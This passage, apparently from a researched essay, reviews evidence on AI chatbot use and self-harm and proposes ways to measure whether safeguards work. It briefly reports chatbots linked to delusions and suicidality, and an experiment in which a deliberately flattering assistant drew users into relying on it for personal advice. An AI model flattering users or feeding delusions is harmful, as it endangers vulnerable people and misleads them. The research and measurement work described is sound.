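Out of more than 10 million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of the search terms. Two researchers read these and identified 38 patients whose notes were consistent with potential harm. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them and suicidality or self-harm in six. The definition of potential harm included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, so a patient could be counted even if the chatbot had refused to answer.

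The figure of six patients in 54,000 does not measure the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search did not include the names of ChatGPT's rivals. The records also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over time, which Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He suspects that there are many more cases than the 38 found. He may be right, but the study had no comparison group, and Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

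*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Everyone who submitted an account believed that a chatbot had caused harm, and nobody verified the accounts. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat them as an early warning that justifies proper surveillance, and draw no conclusion about how common such harm is or what caused it.

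People who were not recruited for having a complaint report both benefit and harm. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Like the Replika users' accounts, these are people's own judgements of what a chatbot did for them.

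### Why distressed people complicate the comparison

Comparing chatbot users with non-users may not show whether chatbots affect self-harm, because distress may itself lead people to use chatbots more. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health support (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.0), after adjustment for factors including age, income and symptoms of depression. The survey measured suicidal thoughts and AI use at the same time, so either could have led to the other.

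A harmless chatbot can look dangerous in such data if people in distress are more likely to use it heavily. Suppose 10% of people are in distress, and their suicide rate is ten times that of other people. Suppose also that 12% of people in distress are heavy users, compared with 5% of other people. The suicide rate among heavy users would then be 57% higher than among everyone else, even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody.

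Adjusting for distress helps only if researchers measured it before the person began using the chatbot. If they measured it afterwards, the chatbot may have caused some of the distress, and adjusting for it would then hide real harm.

Studies that follow people over time can better show which came first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

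The evidence on American adults changed in a similar way when researchers followed people over time. In the one-off survey *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) then analysed repeated surveys as if they came from a randomised trial, using statistical weights to make frequent and infrequent users comparable at the start. Frequent users' depression scores ended up 0.18 points lower than infrequent users' on a 27-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). The researchers suggest that confounding may explain the earlier findings, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and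 Depression*.

This is reassuring about the average adult but provides almost no evidence about suicide. If one frequent user in a thousand got worse by 15 points, the average would move by 0.015 points, far too little to notice. Only 16% of the original participants returned for the follow-up, and people who had become severely ill were probably among the least likely to return. The survey also covered all AI use, including for work.

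### Staggered rollouts

Companies already release many features gradually, so they could randomly choose which users get a safeguard first. Every user would eventually get it, which makes the delay easier to defend than a permanent control group. Researchers have already randomised an assistant's default behaviour on a small scale. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which those given a deliberately flattering assistant became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

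A rollout must last long enough for people to be harmed or helped. If the second group waits only four weeks, detecting a 10% fall in suicides would take about 215 million people per group. Counting hospital visits for self-harm is more practical. If 200 people per 100,000 made such a visit each year, a year-long trial would need about 740,000 people per group to detect a 10% fall.

Hospital visits alone could be a misleading measure of how well defaults work, because deaths can fall while admissions stay high, as in Sri Lanka. A trial should therefore also record deaths, the severity of each injury and the broad class of method.

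To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow everyone in both groups, including those who stopped using the product, and count self-harm wherever it happened. They should also ask a random sample in each group which other chatbots, search engines and forums they had used. A company that looked only at its own conversations would count users who left as successes even if they later harmed themselves.

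### Interrupted time series

Washington's companion chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could study it much as they studied Sri Lanka's later pesticide bans, by comparing monthly hospital visits for self-harm after that date with the earlier trend. States without such a law would provide a second comparison.

The contrast between states will disappear if companies make the same changes nationwide, which some may find simplest. New models released around the same date could also affect the result. Even without these problems, there would be too few deaths to measure the effect, since a state with 1,000 suicides a year can expect the total to vary by about 6% in either direction by chance alone.

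Because this design counts everyone in the state, it includes people who switch to another chatbot. Researchers would still need data on self-harm by broad class of method to detect whether people had switched methods, and surveys of chatbot use to find out whether they had moved to products the law does not cover. Even then, researchers could not tell whether the people who harmed themselves were the ones whose chatbots had changed. Shank and colleagues found the same limitation in studies of means restriction and called for randomised trials or stronger statistical methods.

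### Consented linkage to hospital records

Researchers could link chatbot accounts to medical records to see whether self-harm was less common among people who had received a safeguard. Users could agree to let an independent body match their accounts to hospital and death records and pass the results to researchers without names. The chatbot company would never learn who had been in hospital. Researchers could also follow how each person's use changed before any self-harm, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends.

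If one user in five agreed to take part, a company would have to invite about 166 million people to fill the two groups needed to detect a 10% fall in suicides. Users who hide suicidal thoughts are probably the least likely to agree, a problem that may also have affected the audit of real conversations on Ash.

Records from a single company would miss what people did on other services, so measuring displacement would require records from several companies or a log of the apps each participant used. The medical data should also include outpatient appointments, because a safeguard that reduced reliance on the chatbot might lead some people to see mental health professionals more often. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 28% of the 511 people who answered the question thought they had seen these professionals less often since they began using AI for support.

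### Coroners' data

When coroners and medical examiners investigate a suspected suicide, they could routinely record whether the person had used a chatbot in the preceding weeks, what its replies about suicide contained, and whether any safeguard had been triggered. They would need access to phones and accounts, and would have to ask the same questions in every district.

Records from people who died by suicide would have no comparison group. Researchers could compare each person's final week with earlier weeks. This would remove lasting differences between people, but a crisis may increase both chatbot use and the risk of suicide. Interviews with similar people who had survived a crisis would help provide a comparison, though survivors differ from those who die.

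To capture displacement, investigators would need to record every source the person consulted and in what order. If a chatbot refused to describe a method and the person found the description through a search engine ten minutes later, the refusal delayed their access to the information but did not prevent it. With enough cases, researchers could estimate how often a chatbot provided something that the person could not easily have found elsewhere. That estimate would help a company judge whether its trial needs 16.6 million people per group or 1.7 billion.
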